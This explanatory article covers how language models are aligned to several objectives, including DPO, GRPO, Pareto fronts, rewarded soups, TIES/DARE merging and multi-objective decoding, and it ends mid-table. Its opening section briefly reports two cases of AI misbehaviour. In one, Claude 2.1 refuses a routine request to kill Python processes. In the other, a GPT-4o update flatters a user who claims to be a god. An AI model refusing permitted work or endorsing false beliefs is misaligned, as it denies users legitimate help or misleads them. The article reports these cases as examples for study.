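# Aligning a model to several objectives: sharing information during training or choosing among separately trained models

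## What does it mean to align a model to several objectives at once?

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model to do well on several qualities at once, when improving one can worsen another. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that should be helpful, harmless, honest and concise, and keep to the company's tone. A thorough explanation may help the customer but run too long, and a chatbot tuned for caution will turn away people with ordinary questions. Similar imbalances have appeared in real products. In 2023, Claude 2.1 refused to tell a user how to kill the Python processes on a server, apologising that it should not recommend harming processes. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that it endorsed a user who claimed to be a god. *Reinforcement Learning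 from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes both cases and adds that refusals like Claude's also reflect the instructions a company gives its model.

Each quality on such a list is an *objective*, meaning something a developer can measure with a reward or test score and use to train or judge a model. A developer with four objectives can train four models separately and then pick one or blend them, or can let the objectives affect one another during training. Comparing these options requires some knowledge of the standard training methods and a way to rank models that each have several scores.

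### Training on one objective

The developer starts from a model that already answers questions fluently. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. In the usual version (the Bradley–Terry model) the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard goal in this form:

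maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model π writes, r is the reward and π₀ is the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over π's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly π is penalised for moving away from π₀.

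This tradeoff is worthwhile because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the language model's score from that reward model no longer came with gains in its score from the other.

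Under this goal, the best possible model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model π₀ splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards 1 and 0. The probability of the better answer rises to 73% with β = 1, to 88% with β = 0.5, and to above 99.9% with β = 0.1.

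Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to do without the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, it gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the human comparisons can train the language model directly. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, it minimises

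−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one does.

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), trains on answers the model writes during training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes each more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, so no extra network has to predict rewards. Not all training uses the KL penalty in the formula. Lambert finds it in most training on human preferences as of 2026, but many developers of reasoning models drop it because a check on a maths answer is harder to fool than a reward model and long runs benefit from room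 to explore. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of models trained without the penalty.

Retraining all of a large model's parameters once per objective would be expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. The product of the two is added to the frozen matrix as a correction. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it needs 65,536, or 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. A developer can therefore keep one shared base model and a small adapter for each *specialist*, meaning a model trained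 mainly or wholly on one objective or domain.

### Ranking models that have several scores

With m objectives the reward becomes a vector, r = (r₁, …, rₘ), and a model's results become a list of averages, J₁ to Jₘ. The commonest way back to a single number uses *preference weights*, non-negative numbers w₁ to wₘ that sum to one and state how much each objective counts:

J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₘJₘ(π)

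A weighted reward is practical because the developer can put it in place of r and run all the methods above unchanged. But the effect of the weights depends on the scales of the rewards. If harmlessness runs from 0 to 10 and helpfulness from 0 to 1, equal weights make harmlessness count far more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, add that objectives improve at different speeds, so weights that suit the start of a training run may misdirect it later.

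Some models can be compared without weighting the objectives. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, B scores 0.2 and 0.9, C scores 0.6 on both, and D scores 0.5 on both. C dominates D, so there is no reason to prefer D on these two objectives. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three form the Pareto front of this small set.

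*Hypervolume* measures how good a whole set of models is. It is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of the region that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and B covers another 0.18. They overlap by 0.04, so together they cover 0.32. Adding C raises the total to 0.48, and then adding D doesn't change it.

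Hypervolume figures from different papers are rarely comparable, because the choice of reference point can reverse a ranking. With the reference point at (0, 0), A and B together score 0.32 and D alone scores 0.25. If the reference point moves to (0.3, 0.3), A and B together score zero, since each falls below 0.3 on one objective, while D scores 0.04. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they ask for. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), a study of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour in Llama-3.1-8B, therefore also reports the spread of the solutions and how well the model follows the weights it is given.

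### What a weighted sum can miss

At equal weights, C scores 0.6 and A and B each score 0.55, so C is the best choice. It remains the best while the weight on helpfulness is between 3/7 and 4/7, or roughly 0.43 to 0.57. Outside that range, the best choice is A or B. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.6 does not change the choice, but lowering it from 0.58 to 0.56 drops helpfulness from 0.9 to 0.6. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give this as a reason to distrust hand-tuned weights, since an engineer who wants twice the power output from a plant cannot get it by doubling the weight on power.

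Now suppose that C does not exist. D is then on the Pareto front, because neither A nor B dominates it, and including it raises the hypervolume from 0.32 to 0.41. But no choice of weights selects D, because its weighted score is always 0.5 and the better of A and B always scores at least 0.55. D lies on the origin's side of the straight line from A to B, in a dent in the front. Maximising a weighted sum is like pushing a straight line outwards until it last touches the set of results, and that last contact is never in a dent. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) treats this as a well-known limitation of trying many weights in turn, and Li and colleagues call a point "supported" if some set of weights selects it.

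How much this matters depends on whether the objectives must balance on average or in every answer. A developer could send each prompt to A or B by coin toss and average (0.55, 0.55), which beats D on both objectives, but each answer would come from a model that favours one objective. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction with a commuter, who may want time, cost and comfort to balance over a year of journeys or within every journey. A single language model could in principle reproduce the coin toss, because it already picks its answers at random, so the front of average rewards over all conceivable models has no dents. A dent in a measured front therefore reflects which models the training reached, and a different training procedure might fill it.

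### One balanced model, or a range to pick from

Researchers who align models to several objectives often mix two goals. Some developers want a single model that balances the objectives well, which they can release to everyone, while others want to offer a range of trade-offs so that each user can choose one.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) argue in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that whether to train one policy or several depends on what people know when training starts. If they know how much weight each objective should get, one policy is enough. A transport operator balancing travel time against pollution may not know next month's price for pollution credits, so it does better to prepare a set of policies in advance and choose one when the price is known. Sometimes nobody can name a weight, as when a new train line would spoil a beautiful view. People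 then have to choose among finished alternatives, which Roijers and colleagues argue can be much easier than weighing hypothetical ones. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of a wet clutch, a device that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of trading speed against smoothness and found some better policies, which an engineer who stopped at the first acceptable one would have missed.

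For language models, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the second goal into two requirements. The results should lie on the Pareto front and match the weights the user asked for. Bing's chatbot once offered a crude version of this control, with "More Accurate", "More Balanced" and "More Creative" settings.

The two goals call for different tests. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives every objective equal weight and compares methods by how balanced a profile each one yields. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compare whole fronts. A method can win on one test and lose on the other. Measured from (0, 0), the pair A and B has a larger hypervolume than D alone, but a company that has to release one balanced model would choose D.

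### Conflicting values and different skills

"Objective" also covers two situations that differ quite a lot in training. In one, two rewards score the same answer and conflict. When someone asks how to make a bomb, for example, changes that raise the answer's helpfulness score lower its harmlessness score. No training method removes that conflict, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two, and different users may reasonably want different balances.

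One model could get top scores in both mathematics and coding, because the maths reward scores answers to maths prompts and the coding reward scores answers to coding prompts. The model would only have to behave like the maths specialist on the first and like the coding specialist on the second. If a real model falls short, the cause lies in the training, perhaps limited capacity or new learning that overwrites old. Lambert reports an example from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, in which models learned to navigate city streets from directions such as "north" and "east" and were then tested on "left" and "right". Training on worked examples cut accuracy on the second kind from 80.8% to 1.3%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, which shows that a model can know both sets of directions. Tülu 3, an open model, kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks after a stage of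 reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone.

Many cases fall in between. Li and colleagues train agents to answer correctly while calling few outside tools, and these aims conflict only when a correct answer requires a call. Paunova adds that objectives that rise and fall together, such as helpfulness and engagement, may not need a multi-objective method. A result about merging a maths model with a coding model is therefore weak evidence about merging a helpful model with a harmless one, because one model may be best at both maths and coding, but usually no model is both the most helpful and the most harmless.

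### When the objectives affect one another

The available methods differ in when progress on one objective can influence the others. At one extreme, it never does, because the developer trains the specialists separately, scores them, and releases one. This is the simplest form of *post-hoc selection*, which means choosing by score among finished models or blends of them. The developer can also combine the specialists once, at the end, either by averaging their parameters (*weight merging*) or by training a student model to match their token probabilities on the student's own outputs (*on-policy distillation*). Lambert describes on-policy distillation from roughly ten domain specialists as a popular new step in building large models, though laboratories are far from unanimous about it.

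All the methods further along use *training-time sharing*, in which what is learned for one objective affects the training for another before that training ends. Specialists may train on some of each other's data, or the developer may merge them at intervals and then resume training. In *joint training*, a single run uses data or rewards from all the objectives, so the objectives can affect one another at every step. A *conditioned model* is trained jointly with the preference weights as part of its input, and adjusts its answers to them.

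The moment of sharing and the moment of choosing the weights can come apart, as the table shows for m objectives.

| Arrangement | When objectives affect one another | When someone sets the weights | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one finished specialist | Never | After training | m |
| Merge finished specialists | Once, at the end | After training | m |
| Distil specialists into one student | Once, at the end | Before the distillation | m, plus the distillation |
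| Specialists that exchange data or parameters | Repeatedly | Depends on the method | m linked runs |
| Joint training on a weighted reward | At every step | Before training | One per trade-off |
| Conditioned model | At every step | With each request | 1 |

Lee and colleagues stress the count in the last column. Users may want many more trade-offs than there are objectives, and a separate joint run for each becomes too expensive, while the m specialists are trained only once, however many blends people later ask for. But relying on specialists is risky. If the developer has trained only A and B, picking can return only A or B. Averaging their parameters might produce something like C, something like D, or a model worse than either, and the scores of A and B do not determine which.

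## How do you get a compromise from models that were trained separately?

A developer who has trained only a helpful specialist A and a harmless specialist B has no balanced model C to pick. The developer can either train more models, so that C is among them, or build C from A and B.

### One training run for each trade-off

In multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the developer trains one model on the weighted reward at each point in a grid of preference weights, from (1, 0) through (0.9, 0.1) and so on to (0, 1). After scoring all N models, the developer drops the dominated ones and picks from the rest. Each run trains on the objectives jointly, and the developer chooses a compromise only afterward. Researchers often compare methods that need less compute against this grid.

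If every run found the best possible model for its weights, there would be no dominated models to drop inside the grid, where both weights are positive, because a model that dominated the winner would also have a higher weighted score. But at (1, 0), as Lee and colleagues point out, harmlessness has no weight, so the run can stop at a model that could become more harmless without becoming less helpful. Real runs also fall short of the optimum, so they can produce dominated models inside the grid too.

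The main trouble is the number of runs. With steps of 0.1, the developer shares out ten tenths among m objectives, and the number of ways to do so is

N = (m + 9)! / (10! · (m − 1)!)

That makes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 GPU-hours for 11 runs with LLaMA-2-7B, or about 9.3 each. At that rate, three objectives would take roughly 610 GPU-hours and four about 2,650. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but may miss the trade-off someone wants.

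### Averaging the specialists' parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the number of runs to one per objective. They start every specialist from the same model, train each on its own reward, and then take a weighted average of the parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_mθ_m

Here θᵢ is the list of all of specialist i's parameters. The blend is a single model the same size as one specialist, so it takes no more compute to run. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the two specialists took 18.53 GPU-hours.

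A low-rank adapter's correction is a product BA of two thin matrices. If the developer averages two specialists' B matrices and A matrices separately and then multiplies the averages, the result is ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂), where the middle two terms pair one specialist's matrix with the other's. Computing each adapter's product first and then taking a weighted sum avoids these cross terms. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this by weighting the adapters' outputs.

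Averaging the parameters of two models can fail even when the models compute the same function. For example, one network might have two hidden neurons, the first detecting dogs and the second detecting cats, while another network has the same neurons in the opposite order. In the averaged network, each neuron responds equally to dogs and cats, so the network can't tell them apart.

These two networks lack *linear mode connectivity*. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines it through an error barrier, which is the highest error along the straight line between two networks' parameters minus the average error of the two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly connected. Large vision networks are connected if they share their first epochs of training, according to the summary in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022). In *TIES-Merging*,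 Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) cite work in which accuracy collapsed when researchers interpolated between networks that shared no part of their training. Specialists tuned from one language model share all of its pretraining, which is why the common starting point matters so much.

Rame and colleagues add an argument that applies when θ₁ and θ₂ are close together. To a first approximation, each specialist's output equals the blend's output plus a term proportional to the specialist's displacement from the blend. The displacements, w₂(θ₁ − θ₂) and −w₁(θ₁ − θ₂), cancel when weighted by w₁ and w₂, so the blend's output is approximately the weighted average of the specialists' outputs. The error grows as the square of the distance between the specialists.

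For several rewards, Rame and colleagues turn connectivity into a condition that must hold for every objective k:

J_k(θ(w)) ≥ w₁J_k(θ₁) + … + w_mJ_k(θ_m)

With A at (0.9, 0.2) and B at (0.2, 0.9), the equal blend must score at least 0.55 on both objectives, so C would pass with 0.6 on each and D would fail with 0.5. This means blending must do no worse than sending each prompt to A or B by coin toss. Their second, stronger hypothesis is that the blends trace the Pareto front itself. Nobody knows the true front of a language model, so they compared the blends with grid runs.

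### What the original experiments found

The main language test used LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, to write one-sentence summaries of up to 32 tokens. One reward scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. For a news story about mobs in Malawi hunting supposed vampires, the model trained for completeness included the killings and the response of the UN and the US embassy. Blends of the two models dropped details as the weight shifted toward faithfulness, and the model trained for faithfulness wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

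The blends scored above the straight line between the specialists. To compare whole fronts, Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with ordinary hypervolume. The blends nearly matched the grid with a fraction of the training. They scored 0.367 to the grid's 0.340 on news summaries and 1.176 to its 1.186 on Reddit posts, and both scored 0.140 on image captions.

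These rewards were fairly compatible, though. In the test of a helpful assistant, all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so the result provides little evidence about trading helpfulness against harmlessness. Blending did worse where rewards diverged. In captioning, training on a metric called METEOR lowered the other scores, and there the grid beat the blends. Results for an image generator also worsened when Rame and colleagues added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They concede that the method would probably work poorly with fully opposed rewards, since the specialists trained on them end up further apart.

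One captioning experiment added a model trained on an equal mix of both rewards to the models being blended. This improved the Pareto front, so the original blends had not reached the best available trade-offs. A later method, Bone Soups, trains every model it blends on mixed rewards.

### Merging rules that reduce interference

A plain average treats every change in every parameter alike. Other rules start from the *task vector*, the change that fine-tuning made: τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the shared starting model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds these vectors together and scales the sum:

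θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_m)

When λ = 1/m, this is the plain average again. A larger λ keeps more of each specialist's change. Subtracting a task vector weakens what the specialist learned.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes the success of task arithmetic in vision-language models to weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task without affecting the others. Models specialised in maths and coding can come close to this, but models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness cannot, because both objectives change the same answers.

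**TIES** (trim, elect sign, merge) deals with changes that cancel each other. Yadav and colleagues keep the largest changes in each task vector, by default the top 20%, and reset the rest to zero. For each parameter, they add the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. They then average only the changes with that sign, scale the result by λ and add it to the starting model. Suppose three specialists changed a parameter by +4, −3 and +0.1. The plain average is about +0.4. TIES drops the 0.1, finds a positive total and returns +4 before scaling. TIES keeps the larger change even if the user cares more about the other objective, unless the developer first scales the vectors by the preference weights.

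**DARE** (drop and rescale), from Yu, Yu and colleagues' *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), randomly sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change the same. With p = 0.9, the remaining changes become ten times larger, and those of two specialists overlap in only one parameter in a hundred. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes from supervised fine-tuning, which were mostly smaller than 0.002. The method failed after further pretraining, which produced changes of around 0.03.

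**Singular-vector methods** work on whole matrices, because picking entries one at a time can destroy the structure of a layer's change. Singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple patterns, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of their strength s. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the developer keeps the k strongest patterns from each specialist, shifts their vectors as little as possible until all of them are at right angles, and adds the patterns to the starting layer. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that such merges keep up to 97% of the specialists' accuracy in vision models. *AdaRank* (2025) finds that the strongest patterns help their own task most but can also interfere heavily with the others, so strength is an imperfect guide to which patterns to keep. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) evens out the strengths instead.

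Tests on language models give less reason to prefer the elaborate rules. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging rules, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, perhaps partly because the study used a λ of 0.1 for TIES and 1 for task arithmetic. The benchmarks measure general ability, so a rule that failed to improve on the base model might still balance two rewards well.

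Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that the choice of tasks matters far more than the choice of merging rule. They merged 25 random groups of eight adapters for Mistral-7B, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models' performance. They also averaged eight specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.5% on judging a sentence's sentiment, but from 78.9% to 19.7% on identifying what pronouns refer to. None of the other merging rules prevented the large drop on the pronoun task. These tasks never compete over the same answer, so merging itself caused the losses. Conflicts between parameter changes, which TIES is designed to remove, hardly predicted the failures, while differences between the specialists' internal representations predicted them much better.

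### Choosing the blending coefficients

The simplest choice is to use the preference weights as the coefficients. For a user who wants 70% helpfulness, the helpful specialist gets a coefficient of 0.7. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that this came close to the best available blend, but it isn't guaranteed to. If one reward falls twice as steeply as the other when the parameters move away from its specialist, the best coefficients for equal preference weights in their simplest mathematical model are two thirds for that specialist and one third for the other.

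Alternatively, the developer can search for good coefficients by drawing many sets, building a blend from each, scoring the blends on a validation set and keeping the best. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every blend that no other dominates and offers users all of them. The more elaborate rules have further settings to tune, such as how much TIES trims. *SimMerge* (2026) tunes a TIES-style threshold in this way on validation data.

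Such a search is post-hoc selection, like picking from the grid, except that each candidate needs a scoring run instead of a training run. Four specialists can be blended in 286 ways if the weights vary in steps of 0.1, and trying five values of λ and four levels of trimming on each blend makes 5,720 candidates. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of so many will tend to overstate how good its blend is.

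Much of a merging rule's apparent quality can come from this search. When Yadav and colleagues merged specialists built on a small vision model, task arithmetic scored 60.4 with a standard λ of 0.4 and 70.1 with λ tuned on validation data. Plain averaging scored 65.8, so task arithmetic beat it only after tuning. On T5-Large, a language model, tuning raised TIES from 74.4 to 76.9, still well below the 88.1 of a single model trained on all the tasks together.

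### What separate training buys, and what it needs

Separate runs don't need to communicate, so teams can train specialists at the same time on different machines, or on private data that they may not pool. Each specialist trains on its own reward, which avoids conflicts between rewards whose gradients point in opposite directions and keeps a reward that varies more from dominating another. A developer who misjudged the weights on the objectives can also correct them after training without another run.

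However, the objectives may conflict again when the models are merged. Rame and colleagues trained a model to locate objects in pictures, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Training on all three rewards together produced a model that performed about as well as the original, and so did merging, in equal parts, three models each trained on one reward.

Xu and colleagues trace such interference to the training data, where the more helpful answer in a pair is often the less harmless one. They score every pair with all the reward models and train only on pairs where the rewards largely agree. This should make the specialists easier to merge, but their training is no longer fully separate, since each objective helps choose the data for the others. The filtering also removes the examples on which a compromise is hardest to find.

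Averaging works only if the specialists share an architecture and a starting model, and if training doesn't move their parameters too far apart. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training in two tasks and the averaged models still performed well, so how far the specialists move apart doesn't depend only on training time. Mixing the specialists' next-token probabilities requires only a shared vocabulary, but every specialist then has to run for every token. Li, Du and colleagues warn that linear blends may perform poorly, especially at intermediate mixing weights, which neither specialist was trained for. A developer can check for this by scoring an equal mixture on each objective. If it scores below the specialists' average on all of them, picking one of the two specialists at random would give users better results on average.

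## When does combining finished models match training on the compromise?

Combining separately trained specialists matches training on the compromise directly in one idealised case. Each specialist must be the best possible model for its own reward, all of them must share the same starting model and KL penalty β, and the developer must combine the probabilities they give to whole answers rather than their parameters. Real methods miss these conditions in several ways, some of which reduce performance much more than others.

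### The best compromise is a product of the specialists

For reward rᵢ, the formula for the best model under the KL-penalised goal is

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( rᵢ(x, y)/β )

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Joint training on a weighted reward aims for the same formula with the weighted reward in place of rᵢ:

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_m r_m(x, y)]/β )

Now raise each specialist's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results. Because the weights sum to one, the powers of π₀ multiply back to π₀, while the exponents add up to the weighted reward:

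π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_m(y|x)^w_m ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_m r_m(x, y)]/β )

So the best compromise is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, along with versions for other penalties. The developer can apply it without a reward model or further training, and can change the weights at any time. Joint training has no better target, so if it does better in practice, that is because the specialists are imperfect or the developer only approximated the formula.

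Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer a is helpful but harmful, with rewards (1, 0). Answer b is harmless but useless, with rewards (0, 1). Answer c is a careful reply that scores 0.7 on both. The starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 0.2. The helpful specialist's probabilities are 81% for answer a, 0.5% for b and 18% for c. For the harmless specialist, the figures for a and b are swapped.

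At equal weights, the geometric mean of c's two probabilities is still 18%. For a and b it is √(0.813 × 0.0055), or about 7%, because each is very unlikely under one of the specialists. After rescaling, c has 58% and the other two have 21% each. This mixture earns about 0.62 on each objective, while sending each prompt to one of the specialists at random earns about 0.54. Although neither specialist gives c the highest probability, together they contain enough information to find it. The penalty also smooths out the sudden jumps that a weighted sum alone produces. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 1, c's share falls from 58% to 47% to 18%.

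The mixture can also favour a middling answer that scores worse than a coin toss. If c scored only 0.4 on both objectives, each specialist would give it 5% but the equal mixture would give it 23%. The mixture would then score 0.48 on each objective and the coin toss 0.50. The mixture is still the best model under the penalised goal, because the coin toss is further from the starting model, but a developer who cared only about the rewards would prefer the coin toss.

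If two specialists were trained with different penalties β₁ and β₂, combining them with powers w₁ and w₂ produces the compromise for reward weights proportional to w₁/β₁ and w₂/β₂. For this formula to apply, the target must be a weighted sum of rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of target, the average reward among the worst fraction α of a model's answers. Changing α changes the objective non-linearly, so the formula gives no guarantee for mixing a cautious model with a less cautious one. In the paper, a single model trained across many values of α did as well as such mixing or better.

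### What a weak penalty erases

Only the ratio r/β matters in these formulas, so lowering β has the same effect as enlarging the rewards. Rame and colleagues used 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for their other language tasks, with rewards on scales of their own. In the three-answer example, the same change makes a large difference:

| Answer | Helpful specialist, β = 0.2 | Equal mixture, β = 0.2 | Helpful specialist, β = 0.05 | Equal mixture, β = 0.05 |
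|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (1, 0) | 81% | 21% | 99.75% | 1.8% |
| b (0, 1) | 0.5% | 21% | 1 in 490 million | 1.8% |
| c (0.7, 0.7) | 18% | 58% | 0.25% | 96% |

In theory, combining the specialists now works even better. The mixture scores 0.69 on each objective, while the coin toss scores 0.50. But the calculation depends on ratios between tiny probabilities. Near the end of its training, the helpful specialist writes c about once in 400 answers and should write b about once in 490 million. A model that learns from its own samples will never sample b at that rate, so it gets no signal about whether b's probability should be one in a million or one in a billion.

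Suppose training leaves each specialist giving the other's favourite answer once in 100,000 times, with c at its correct probability. Each specialist behaves almost exactly as it should on its own, but in the equal mixture c falls from 96% to 28%, and the reward on each objective falls from 0.69 to 0.56. DPO is less exposed to this problem because it trains on fixed pairs, but only if those pairs include answers like b and c.

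Shi and colleagues prove a limit on such inherited errors. Let L be the largest gap between the log-probability a specialist gives any answer and the ideal one, and let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the starting model to the specialists. The mixture then falls short of the best penalised score by at most 2β·exp(C)·L. The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. Errors of at most L in the specialists' log-probabilities shift the logarithm of their weighted product by at most L, and rescaling shifts it by at most L again, which gives a limit of 2βL.

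Small errors therefore stay small, but L counts the error on every answer, including answers a specialist never writes. In the example just given, L is about 8.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.85 on rewards that run from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early, which keeps the specialists near the starting model and therefore keeps C small. Stopping early doesn't keep L small, because the model can still be far from its ideal on some answers.

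With no penalty, even perfect specialists don't reveal which answer is the good compromise. Shi and colleagues give an example with four answers. One has rewards (1, −1), another has (−1, 1), and of the other two, one is the good compromise with (0.5, 0.5) and one has (0, 0). The perfect specialist for the first reward always writes the answer with (1, −1), and the perfect specialist for the second always writes the one with (−1, 1). They do this whichever of the other two answers is the good compromise.

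To prevent this, a penalty must become infinitely steep as an answer's probability approaches zero. The KL divergence meets this condition, but total variation and chi-squared, two other common measures, do not. Reasoning specialists trained without such a penalty therefore lack this guarantee, although a run that stops before it converges will still give the other answers some probability.

### Mixing one token at a time

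Nobody can compute the exact mixture for a language model, because the rescaling factor is a sum over every possible answer. Shi and colleagues get around this with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which looks only for the single most probable answer and so needs no rescaling. They show that this is also the answer the starting model rates most probable among all those whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold. MOD then searches for it greedily. At each step it runs every specialist on the text so far and picks the token with the highest value of

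w₁ log π₁(token | text) + … + w_m log π_m(token | text)

This rule applies to the usual KL penalty. If the specialists were trained with the KL divergence in the other direction, MOD instead uses a weighted harmonic mean of their probabilities.

MOD's greedy search introduces a separate error because it leaves out part of the next token's probability. Under the exact mixture, that probability is the token-level product multiplied by the sum of the specialists' weighted product over all possible continuations. This sum is 1 if the specialists assign the same probabilities to everything that follows, and it approaches 0 as their predictions diverge.

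Suppose two specialist models each start with "Well" or "Sure" with equal probability. After "Well", one gives two continuations probabilities of 99% and 1%, while the other gives them 1% and 99%. After "Sure", the models agree completely. Token-level mixing at equal weights gives the openings equal probability, but the exact mixture starts with "Well" only 17% of the time, because the models disagree about what follows it.

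Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in a real model in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that suit both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token put too much weight on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.", because a bland opening word is likely under both prompts whatever follows it. They also scored 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the product of whole-answer probabilities, but at only 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

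Chan and colleagues correct the token-level error with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several partial answers in parallel. The method weights each partial answer to correct for the error so far, and occasionally replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. With enough partial answers, the samples approach the exact mixture. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten partial answers, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as database queries and school mathematics. For products of models, a closer approximation generally brought higher accuracy.

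Multiplying the models' probabilities also works better than averaging them. Averaging whole-answer probabilities is the same as picking a model at random, so its expected accuracy can't exceed that of the best model in the group. But these tasks have correct answers that both models can find, so the gains may not carry over to rewards that conflict.

### How multi-objective decoding performed

Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaMA-2-7B in 2024. For summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD's Pareto front was generally above those of rewarded soups and a grid of joint training runs. For an assistant trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives but trailed joint training on harmlessness and humour.

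Their best-known figure is a 12.8% improvement over rewarded soups when all three objectives count equally. It comes from these scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
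| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

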